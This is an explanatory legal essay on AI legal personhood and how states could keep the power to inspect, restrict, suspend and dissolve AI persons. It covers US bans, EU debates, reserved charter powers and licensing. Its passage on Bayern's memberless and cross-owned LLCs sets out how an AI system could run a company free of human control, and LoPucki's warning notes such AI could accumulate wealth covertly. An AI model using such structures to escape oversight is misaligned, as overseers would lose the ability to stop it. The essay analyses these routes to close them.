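# Keeping Human Regulatory Authority over AI Systems if They Are Granted Legal Personhood

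## What is legal personhood, and does having it free anyone from regulation?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, universities, cities and states. Lawyers call a human being a natural person. Every other legal person is a juristic (or artificial) person, which the law creates for a purpose such as running a business. Legislators and legal scholars are now debating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become a juristic person too, able to own property, make contracts and be sued. Much of that debate is about whether a state that gave an AI system this status could still inspect it, restrict it and shut it down.

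*Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) traces juristic persons to Roman cities, which could own property and make contracts in their own names. Medieval monks could not own property, so in the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries fictional persons. A monastery could then hold its own assets, but it could not be excommunicated. Like juristic persons ever since, it had some of the legal positions of a human being and lacked others.

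### A bundle of separate positions

Scholars disagree about what makes an entity a legal person. On the traditional account, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, holding any legal right or duty is enough, and in some versions the capacity to hold one is enough. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, point out the awkward result that animals, trees and rivers would be legal persons wherever a rule protects them.

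Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, which treats personhood much as lawyers often treat ownership, as a collection of positions that the law can grant separately. Passive positions require no ability to act. They include protection of life and bodily integrity, the ability to own property, and the guarantee that nobody can own the holder. Active positions include making contracts without a representative and answering for one's own wrongs. An infant has only passive positions. A company can contract and sue, but it cannot marry, and EU data protection law gives it no rights over its data. Kurki concedes that the theory leaves no sharp line between persons and non-persons, whereas the Orthodox View draws a fairly clear one. For a legislature, this matters less than the fact that companies, infants and adults already hold different sets of positions.

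Novelli (2023), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, applies the same idea to AI. A legislature could choose what an AI system's personhood includes. Limited personhood is a status that grants only specifically listed legal capacities, such as owning property or being sued. "AI person" is shorthand for an AI system, or an entity managed by one, that has limited personhood.

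The usual terms for the contents of the bundle come from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who observed in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. Kurki gives the example of a woman who looks at her neighbour's garden from her house. She has a right to look, in the sense that she breaks no duty by looking, but the neighbour may still put up a tall fence. Her right is a liberty, which puts nobody else under a duty to help. Hohfeld paired each such position with the matching position of the other party.

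| Position | Meaning | The other party's side | Example with an AI person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes the holder a duty | A duty | A customer must pay the AI person for work it has delivered |
| Liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain from an act | No claim that the holder refrain | The AI person may bid for a contract, and a rival may outbid it |
| Power | The holder can change legal relations by its own act | Exposure to the change | By accepting an offer, the AI person binds itself and a supplier |
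| Immunity | Someone else cannot change the holder's legal position | No power to make the change | A constitutional rule stops the legislature from cancelling the AI person's status |

The capacity to own, contract and sue consists mostly of claims, liberties and powers. The owner of a warehouse has a claim that strangers keep out, a liberty to use the building and a power to sell it. Ownership also gives some immunity against other private parties, since a stranger cannot sell the warehouse without the owner's consent. But the state can rewrite the rules of ownership or abolish the owner's legal form, and immunity against that needs a separate source, such as a constitution, a human rights treaty or a binding promise in the grant of personhood. A legislature could therefore let an AI system own, contract and sue while keeping the power to change or withdraw its status.

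### A company, a child and a river

Companies are legal persons and can do nearly everything in commerce that a human being can, but the state still has extensive power over them. A company exists because somebody registered it under a statute. The legislature can amend that statute, and a registrar or court can dissolve a company that breaks its terms. If the company is a bank, a supervisor can also examine its books and stop it from taking deposits. Kurki describes one family of theories on which a corporation has only the rights that the law has explicitly granted it. Actual law doesn't fit these theories neatly, especially in the United States, where corporations hold some constitutional rights against the government.

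A child is in nearly the opposite position. An infant can own a house, but a guardian has to manage it, and the law grants the child powers in stages. Kurki's example is Finland's Act on the Freedom of Religion. Custodians decide the religious affiliation of a child under 12. From 12, nobody can change it without the child's written consent. From 15, the child may join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and an adult decides alone. The legislature can raise or lower these ages, but it may not declare that the child is no longer a legal person, because human rights law guarantees that status to every human being who has been born. Kurki insists that this guarantee is itself a piece of law, since states have in the past withheld personhood from slaves and stripped it from prisoners. The child's immunity from losing personhood therefore comes from human rights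 obligations, not from a capacity for business, which an infant lacks.

In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, with human guardians to act for it. According to the summary in Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, the river has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", and it now owns the parts of the riverbed that belonged to the Crown. But people may still fish and navigate there, and existing permits to use the water stayed in force. The river's status also rests on an ordinary statute, and the version of New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017) dated 10 July 2026 includes a list of amendments. Repeal would break a settlement with the Māori of the Whanganui and be politically damaging for a government, but the river's rights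 as a legal person do not include a veto over Parliament.

Critics of AI personhood doubt that personhood would stay separate from immunity to regulation. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. The worry is reasonable, given that American corporations were created by statute and later gained constitutional protection from the courts. But this is a prediction about what judges and legislators would do after granting personhood, and it does not show that the capacity to trade itself confers immunity. If the prediction is right, a legislature has good reason to write the state's powers into the statute from the start.

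### What regulatory authority consists of

Regulatory authority is the public power to license, inspect, restrict, alter, suspend and end an entity or its activity. For an AI person, licensing means deciding whether it may begin to operate, and inspecting means examining its accounts, records and software. Restricting it means barring it from certain markets or tools. Altering it can mean changing the legal capacities its status gives it or changing the system itself, such as by compulsory retraining. Suspending it means halting it for a time. Ending it means dissolving the legal person, deleting the system, or both.

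When software runs a company, the last two powers, dissolution and shutdown, apply to different things. A registrar can strike off the company while the model that managed it keeps running on somebody's servers, and an operator can shut down the model while the company's debts and contracts survive. A statute that mentions only one of these powers would therefore leave either the software running or a company with creditors and no manager.

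In Hohfeld's terms, most of these are powers held by the state. Inspection also gives the state a claim, because the entity has a duty to open its books. An AI person would be free of regulation only to the extent that some rule gave it an immunity or relieved it of such a duty. That rule might protect it from one of the six powers but not the other five.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what American law would allow if a future AI system were a natural person with something like a right to continued existence. They conclude that the government could still require an off-switch, meaning a reversible suspension that stores the system's state and its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves), but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their case rests on general principles for balancing rights and on due process, the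 rules of fair procedure that bind the government. No court has ruled on such a system. If they are right, even a full set of human-type rights would leave the power to suspend largely intact, and the serious legal dispute would be over permanent deletion.

Limited personhood involves far less than that, and it comes in degrees. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) grades the possible arrangements by how separate the AI system's assets are from its owner's, how freely it can make binding transactions, and how often it is liable for harm in place of someone else. At the low end is a bank's trading software, whose trades are all legally the bank's own. In the middle is a subsidiary run by an AI system, which Kurki compares with the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with. The master was liable only up to the value of the fund and could take it back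 at will. At the high end is an AI-run company that no owner can take back, which Kurki would accept as a legal person in its own right. Even then, the legislature can still amend the statute that makes such a company possible.

### Why anyone proposes it

Most legal proposals start from a gap in accountability. Novelli imagines a software agent that trades in used cars and learns on its own that bait advertising is profitable. If the program was sound when it was sold and its user handled it properly, a court may find nobody negligent, leaving the victims without compensation. Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, would help them, but Novelli fears that always imposing it on the manufacturer would discourage production. The suggested remedy is to give the AI system its own assets, paid in by the people who develop, supply and use it, so that victims have something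 to claim against. A similar concern lay behind the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of "electronic persons". Novelli admits that if such accidents prove rare, an ordinary no-fault rule might be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem as a "legal attribution gap", but proposes registering AI systems as legal objects rather than persons, with each system tied to one or more identified legal persons.

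Other proposals start from moral status, the idea that an AI system might matter morally for its own sake, whatever the law says. If a system could suffer, or could reason and govern itself as people do, the grounds for protecting human beings might extend to it. Recent writers on both sides of the personhood debate mostly doubt that existing systems qualify. Alexander and Simon, who take AI rights seriously, judge that today's language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose AI personhood, think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all. Moral status also might not require legal personhood. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots. Such an Act could give the robots some rights while leaving them, like animals today, without legal personhood.

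It matters a great deal to regulators which of these reasons lies behind a grant of personhood. Filling an accountability gap requires that the AI system have assets and can be sued, which gives it no reason to resist a regulator. Concern for the system's own sake leads towards immunities from ownership, alteration and deletion. Kurki states that making an AI system an independent commercial actor implies nothing about its moral worth, so a legislature can fill the accountability gap without accepting that the system deserves protection for its own sake.

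### No AI system is a legal person yet

As of late 2026, no legislature or court is known to have made an AI system a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre reported in November that at least four American states rule out AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a company run entirely by an AI agent (an AI system that acts towards a goal without routine human supervision). Novelli and colleagues expect courts to hold back from granting personhood unless a legislature acts first.

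Some statutes sound as if they grant legal personhood. Virginia gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki reads this as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules without writing them out again, and notes that the same statute also refers to the rights of bicycles. A driver who crushed one of these robots would presumably compensate its owner, not the robot.

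The best-known supposed exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017 that it had made the robot a citizen. Korosec (2017), in *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, reported that this was the first such award in the world. Two weeks later, Katznelson (2017), in *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status*, noted that the Saudi government had disclosed no details and that many suspected a publicity stunt. Hanson's chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, acknowledged that the robot was far from having the understanding that citizenship would ordinarily require.

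That concession matters less to the legal question than the missing details do, because a company is a legal person even though it understands nothing either. A statute sets out what a company can own, what it can sign and what it is liable for. Nobody has pointed to a Saudi law or ruling that does this for Sophia, or to any property, contract or lawsuit in the robot's name. Kurki returned to the case in 2023, found the legal implications "extremely unclear" and, for lack of evidence to the contrary, considered it a marketing stunt.

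## Do existing laws already rule AI personhood in or out?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of AI personhood, and in 2020 it rejected the idea. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had first raised it in a draft report on robots and civil law, circulated in May 2016. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage that robots cause. One was to create a new legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was a request that created no rights and bound nobody, because the Commission drafts EU legislation and Parliament does not.

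In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, rejected any legal status for robots or AI systems. It argued that manufacturers would take less care to prevent harm if the robot had to pay for it instead of them. AI and robotics experts also opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. The Commission never proposed the new status, and on 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted a resolution on civil liability that called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. This resolution was not binding either, so the episode neither granted AI personhood in Europe nor banned it.

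### The four American bans

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in March 2022. Under the statute, AI, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). The legislators did not define personhood or say which officials may not grant it. They placed the ban among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, so it presumably applies mainly to judges.

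A second sentence preserves the status of any company, municipality or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains why it was added. The first version of the bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception, which would have included human beings and arguably corporations. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, returned to the committee six days later with a corrected bill.

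An early draft of a North Dakota bill would have denied both AI and corporations personhood "or any right personhood entails". The version that passed, *House Bill No. 1361*, only excludes AI from the general definition of "person" in the state's code. It took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). The definition governs how judges and officials read the word "person" in other North Dakota statutes, but it does not stop anyone from giving an AI system a particular right in different words. Liebman therefore does not count North Dakota's law as a true ban, although many commentators do.

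Utah has the broadest ban. Since 1 May 2024, under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or any of ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) defines a governmental entity as a court, the state legislature, a local legislative body, or any other public body that decides cases or makes rules. The ban does not bind private parties. It covers every kind of personhood, including a company-like status, because the Utah Legislature defined the term as the legal rights and obligations either of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". Because the definition includes obligations, a Utah court could not hold an AI system itself liable for anything.

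Utah's list includes the legislature, but a legislature generally cannot bind its successors by ordinary statute, so a later majority could create an AI person and amend the ban in the same bill. Until then, the ban constrains judges and agencies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, challenged the ban in January 2025, calling it vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May on justiciability grounds, meaning that the dispute was not one for a court to decide. The court did not rule on whether the ban is constitutional.

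Tennessee followed in April 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* summarises the new law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee code. The House passed the bill by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. The Senate removed the original bill's definitions of "life" and "natural person" through an amendment recorded in LegiList's *SB 837*. The remaining definition works like North Dakota's. So if a Tennessee statute forbids any "person" to trade without a licence, the duty falls on the human being or company behind an AI system, not on the system itself.

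### Bills that stalled and one still to come

Legislators introduced similar bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). One of them, Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard's House Bill 3546, passed the House by 94 votes to 2 on 23 March 2026. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows that a Senate committee approved it on 16 April, but the full Senate never voted on it. Maynard, who may introduce a new version, said afterwards that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year", according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

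Ohio's House Bill 469 is more ambitious and has made less progress. The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists it as in a House committee. In June 2026, Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers at Paul, Weiss, described it as "seemingly dead" in *The Personhood Predicament*. Besides denying AI personhood, the bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" (quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*). It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a corporation, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm they cause.

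In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, whereas Republicans sponsored the bans in Idaho and Utah, where the votes split largely along party lines. Her bill and the lopsided votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma suggest that opposition to AI personhood now has support in both parties.

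### Why legislators want the bans

AI was an afterthought in the first personhood bans. Nichols told Idaho's legislators that campaigners were using personhood to keep natural resources out of use, and that farmers feared rights for livestock. When a colleague asked, Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking such rights and called the bill "proactive". The main example involving machines was a planned Texas brothel whose robots would supposedly get workers' rights, a story Liebman treats as part of a moral panic. In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks worried mainly that environmentalists would use personhood as a weapon. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, which includes AI.

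More recent sponsors do focus on AI, and many argue from human dignity. Tennessee's sponsors pointed to chatbots on election ballots, companies exploring AI chief executives, and suicides among people who had become attached to chatbots. Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life" (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). In Oklahoma, Maynard argued that people make machines to serve them, and that the law should never raise a machine to a human being's level (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026).

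Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, finds this reasoning incoherent. After corresponding with Nichols and interviewing Brooks, Kalantry concluded that both treated "person" as meaning a genetic human being. That definition cannot explain why corporations are persons in both states. A senator in Idaho had raised the same problem at a hearing, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations. The criticism is sound as legal theory, since juristic persons have never needed to resemble human beings. But it does not show that the bans are bad policy, because a legislature may decide that companies are useful legal persons and that AI systems would be dangerous ones.

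The sponsors' other argument is about accountability. Maynard wanted to ensure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, wanted to stop defendants from arguing that "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*. Kalantry criticizes the sponsors' logic but reaches the same conclusion, because if an AI system were a person, its maker could leave victims to sue a defendant with little money. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) likewise argues that courts should treat AI as a tool under ordinary product liability law.

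This is the better argument for a ban, but none of the four laws does much to hold anyone accountable. AI systems were not legal persons before the bans, so the bans did not change who pays for harm. They only remove the chance that a judge will recognise an AI system as a person, which Novelli and colleagues thought unlikely without legislation. A rule on who pays would do more. Ohio's bill contains one, and California has separately barred defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that personhood for software would create serious liability problems. But he considered it a more pressing problem that people are confused about whether a chatbot is legally a product or a service, since different liability rules apply to each.

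### What the critics say

The guest commentary in AI Frontiers opposes the bans because they rule out options that might prove useful. If an AI agent owned property, courts could fine it or cut off its access to computing power, and this might give it a reason to obey the law. The commentary acknowledges that nobody knows whether such incentives would work on real systems, and that an AI system could also use property rights to accumulate wealth and power at human expense. It suggests narrower bans instead, such as on AI systems voting or marrying humans. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, considers both a permanent ban and a grant of personhood premature.

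These critics have a point about the breadth of the laws. Utah's legislators did not distinguish between a right to vote and the capacity to be sued, which raise different dangers. A supporter of the bans could reply that a narrow list of prohibited rights would always have gaps, and that a legislature can add exceptions to a broad ban once someone shows a need for them. Which approach is safer depends largely on how readily legislators would revisit a ban.

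Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, thinks the laws banning AI personhood make it too unlikely that legislators will revise them. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that none of them distinguishes current AI systems from later ones, sets out a procedure for scientific review, or has a sunset clause, which would make the law lapse unless legislators renewed it. He would have given Oklahoma's bill a ten-year sunset. An alternative is to require legislators to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed.

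Laws that ban AI personhood are ordinary statutes, which a simple majority can normally repeal, so Rost overstates the case in writing that every one of them closes the question permanently. But somebody has to organise that majority, whereas a sunset clause would bring the question back to the legislature automatically. Rost also fears that officials will treat a ban as settling the science, and cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a US health agency from using federal money to promote gun control. The amendment did not prohibit research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. Rost acknowledges that the AI laws work differently, since they do not restrict research funding.

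The four enacted laws don't mention consciousness, which weakens this part of the criticism. But the objection is strong against the bills from Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin that declare AI cannot be conscious. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Legislators cannot resolve that uncertainty by voting on it, and they don't need to resolve it to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm.

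### A company with no human members

The bans are all directed at AI systems as such. Years before most of them, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern had described a way to give software the benefits of personhood without any legislature granting it. The method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a business form common in the United States. Its owners, called members, normally lose only what they have put in if the company fails. They can organise it almost however they like through a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, set out these steps:

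1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a specified autonomous system determines.
3. The founder withdraws, leaving a company with no members and an algorithm in charge.

The company, not the software, is the legal person. It owns the bank account, signs the contracts and appears in court. The operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's output, much as a lease can tie the rent to a published price index without making the index a party to the lease. Under Bayern's agreement, the company buys a server when the program produces a certain result, rather than when a manager decides to, as under a conventional agreement.

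The usual objection is that a company cannot continue without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any members. Bayern answers that this is a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, examined New York's LLC statute, the uniform act and the case law on personhood, and concluded that the memberless company would not work. If a court agreed with Scherer, the software would still have had up to 90 days to trade.

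Bayern also proposes a version that avoids the objection. The founder creates two LLCs with identical operating agreements that put an algorithm in control, makes each LLC a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has exactly one member, so a rule against memberless companies does not apply, although no human owns either company. Corporate statutes often restrict voting by companies that own each other's shares, but LLC statutes generally have no such restriction. Scherer rejects the memberless version but accepts that an AI system could effectively control an LLC and so have the functional equivalent of personhood.

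A founder could get much the same result more easily by remaining a member and never intervening. The company would then satisfy any requirement to have a member, and ordinary company law does not generally require an owner to supervise day-to-day business. So the dispute over memberless companies probably matters less in practice than its prominence in the literature suggests.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2017), Lynn LoPucki warned that such companies would make AI much more dangerous. LoPucki expected them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most because there is nobody to arrest. A company would also give an algorithm a legal identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it was not human. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. They often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company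 can move its registration to a more permissive jurisdiction. Jurisdictions that compete for registration fees also have little reason to be strict.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay took a more favourable view in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. They agreed that companies without human direction could enter the legal system under existing law. But they argued that putting an AI agent inside a legal entity could reduce bad behaviour by giving claimants and regulators a defined target for legal action. They also proposed research on building legal rules into AI agents and on training other AI systems to check compliance.

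Both arguments were forecasts, made before there was any record of how companies behave when no human controls them. They also conflict less than they appear to, because the benefit Gervais and Nay describe depends on the authorities knowing which AI agent operates through which company, and LoPucki warns that they will not know. Compulsory disclosure would therefore strengthen Gervais and Nay's case and answer part of LoPucki's warning, though criminals would have a strong incentive to file false information.

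Some governments are openly considering such companies. Delaware is exploring a special company form for AI agents, and in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "automated companies" that could operate without human employees. As Forrest and Caravello recount, Milei argued in the *Financial Times* that limited liability had made the modern corporation possible and that AI-run companies would need it too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal status for such companies could give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system.

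### Would a ban on AI personhood stop an AI-run company?

Suppose an AI agent runs an LLC that arranges freight deliveries. The LLC sues a customer over an unpaid invoice, and the customer objects that an AI is not a person, so it cannot sue.

In North Dakota the objection would almost certainly fail. The state's *Other general definitions* count an "organization" as a "person" and a limited liability company as an "organization", so an LLC is a person regardless of who or what makes its decisions. The result in Tennessee should be the same. As filed, the bill expressly kept corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition of "person", according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025), and the later amendment was about machines, not companies.

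Idaho's ban is harder to apply, because the clause that protects companies refers to entities the state recognised before July 2022. This most naturally means kinds of entity, so the clause would protect an LLC formed in 2026. A new type of company designed for AI agents would fall outside it, and a court would have to decide whether to treat the company or the AI as the person. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and the personhood of companies that AI operates, and argues for repealing the ban.

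The customer would have the best chance in Utah, where a court may not "recognize" legal personhood in AI. A lawyer could argue that a memberless company controlled by an algorithm is in effect the AI system itself, so enforcing the company's contracts would recognise the system as a person. No court has ruled on this argument, but it would probably fail, especially if the company still had a human member. The rights belong to the company, which the state registered, and Utah's legislators did not tell judges to look past the registration to who controls the company. Forrest likewise suspects that a company whose only asset is an AI model might get round the bans, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address companies run by non-persons.

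The bans could still prevent an AI system from holding a position that the law reserves for a "person". Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that American law requires a corporation's managers to be natural persons but allows any legal person to manage other kinds of firm. An AI system therefore could not sit on a corporation's board even without a ban. But an LLC's manager can be another company, and Bayern's method does not appoint the software to any position.

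Ohio's bill comes closer to addressing the problem because it would prohibit an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager. Caravello thinks this would be enough to require a human in the job, but the human could hold it in name only. The founder could appoint a cousin as manager under an agreement that obliges the cousin to carry out whatever the software decides, and the company would comply with the prohibition while operating as before.

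To stop a company that no human being controls, a legislature has to regulate the company's structure and forget about the status of the software. A clause along these lines would do it:

> Every company must have at least one human manager with the power to overrule, suspend and replace any automated system that acts for it. An operating agreement may not remove or limit that power. A company that has had no such manager for 30 days is dissolved.

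The words "human being" rule out the arrangement in which two companies own each other, since neither company could fill the position. The second sentence covers the cousin who holds the position but only follows instructions. It also prevents the founder from contracting out of the rule, the method Bayern uses to avoid the 90-day limit. The third sentence sets a date from which a registrar or court can act.

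| Wording | Would it stop a company with no human members? | Would it stop a company whose human owner never intervenes? |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" does not include AI (North Dakota, Tennessee) | No | No |
| Public bodies may not recognise personhood in AI (Utah) | Probably not, but no court has ruled | No |
| AI may not be an officer, director or manager (Ohio's bill) | Only if a court treats the software as a manager | Not if a human being holds the title |
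| A human manager must have power to overrule the AI, or the company dissolves | Yes, if the authorities enforce it | No, but a human being could stop the AI at any time |

A legislature that wanted to prohibit AI management altogether would have to go further and invalidate any company decision that a human had not approved. This would disrupt many ordinary firms that already let software reorder stock, set prices or trade shares without human approval. Requiring only that a human have the power to intervene would let those firms continue as they are.

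Even the stricter clause would depend on enforcement. A registrar would need to know who the human manager was and be able to check that this person existed and could switch the system off. The clause would also have to cover companies registered elsewhere that do business in the state. Otherwise the founder of the freight company could register it in a more permissive state and keep serving the same customers.

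## Which legal powers keep an artificial person under public authority?

States have had two centuries of practice at controlling the legal persons they create, and one of their main tools is a reserved power to alter the charters they grant. This tool came out of *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature had tried to turn Dartmouth College, a private college with a royal charter, into a state university. The trustees resisted, and the US Supreme Court ruled for them because it considered the charter a contract, which the Constitution forbids a state to impair. Justice Joseph Story wrote that legislatures could keep the authority to alter future charters, but that it "must be reserved in the grant" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong).

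A reserved power is a clause by which a legislature keeps the right to amend or withdraw a legal status it has granted. Massachusetts put one in an 1831 general law that covered every later charter. Delaware's constitution of the same year required a power of revocation in every new act of incorporation. But *A Home for Corporations* (Hanrahan, 2021) explains that existing companies escaped the requirement because the Dartmouth ruling had made their charters contracts. The same problem could arise with AI, so a legislature would be wise to include a reserved power in the statute before anyone registers the first AI person.

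### Amending or repealing the status

Massachusetts chartered the Marginal Freight Railway Company in 1867 to run a line through the streets of Boston. Five years later the legislature repealed the charter and let a new company take the tracks in return for compensation. A shareholder sued, and in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislature could repeal the charter without giving a reason. The company could no longer run cars through the streets, but it kept its horses, stables, cash and the debts owed to it, and the courts would protect shareholders' and creditors' claims to those assets.

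Legislatures have also used this reserved power for smaller changes. New York gave a city seven seats on a company's board instead of four and cut the other shareholders' seats from nine to six, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Miller v. State* (1872). In the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879), the Court let Congress make the Pacific railroads set money aside towards their debts. In *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872), it let South Carolina withdraw a railway's tax exemption because the legislature had not placed the exemption outside its reserved power. On these precedents, a legislature could still give an AI-run company a human director, or make it build up a compensation fund, years after it registered.

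Repeal would affect an AI-run company differently from a railway. When an ordinary company loses its charter, its shareholders can carry on a similar business in their own names. Software has no legal capacity of its own, so after repeal it could make contracts only on behalf of another person. A human owner might keep using it, but would be personally liable for the business. The ruling in *Greenwood* also depends on there being shareholders to receive the remaining property. If a company had no human members, the statute would have to specify who gets its property.

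Creditors need protection too. The Delaware Code's *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter* lets the state's legislature change or abolish its corporation law at will, but preserves remedies for liabilities that a company has already incurred. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft law for companies managed by AI agents, reserves a similar power but doesn't mention remedies. Somebody injured by such a company a week before repeal would have to rely on general principles such as those in *Greenwood*. Copying the Delaware Code's sentence on remedies into the draft would remove the doubt about whether that person could still bring a claim.

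The main weakness of a reserved power is that using it requires a legislature to act, which takes time and votes. The Delaware Constitution, for example, requires a two-thirds vote of each house to pass a general incorporation law. By the time a majority agrees that AI-run companies were a mistake, many people may depend on them. Because the process is slow, the power is poorly suited to stopping a single company that is doing immediate harm, and is best used to change the rules for all such companies.

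### Limits on purpose

Early charters also named the business a company could carry on. The Marginal company, for example, could haul freight through Boston but not open a bank. Under the doctrine of *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), courts could treat a contract outside a company's purposes as void. As late as *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a corporation could make no contract its charter did not authorise.

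Company law largely gave up limiting companies to their stated purposes because the limits hurt people who dealt with companies in good faith. A supplier might deliver goods and then find that the buyer could avoid paying by arguing that it had lacked the power to buy them. Founders also drafted purpose clauses so long that they excluded almost nothing, and states that competed for registrations stopped requiring a specific purpose. Delaware now lets a corporation carry on any lawful business, and neither side can usually get out of a contract by arguing that it fell outside the corporation's purposes.

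The case for purpose limits is stronger when software is in charge. Suppose the agent that runs a freight company starts trading electricity futures. Each trade may be lawful and even profitable, but nobody has assessed the agent for this work. A narrow statement of purpose would let a regulator intervene without first proving harm. The Delaware draft revives purpose limits by requiring a reasonably detailed statement of purpose and confining the company's powers to it.

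Limiting a company to its stated purpose may also revive the old unfairness to outsiders. Under the draft, the law treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in a company's public filings, so a court might refuse to enforce a supplier's contract that fell outside the stated purpose. A legislature can avoid this by letting the regulator act on a breach of purpose while leaving the contract binding. It would still have to control how purposes are worded, since one as broad as "logistics and related commercial activities" barely restricts the company.

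### Licensing and registration

Registration and licensing both come before an entity starts work, but licensing involves more judgement. A registrar mostly checks that the forms are complete and the fee is paid. A licensing authority decides whether the applicant may do the work, and on what conditions. Most companies only need to register, but banks, insurers and airlines also need a licence.

A licensing rule can also keep AI out of an occupation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware law that took effect on 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. The rule would apply even if another statute made an AI agent a legal person, but it would not prevent a licensed doctor from signing whatever the software recommends.

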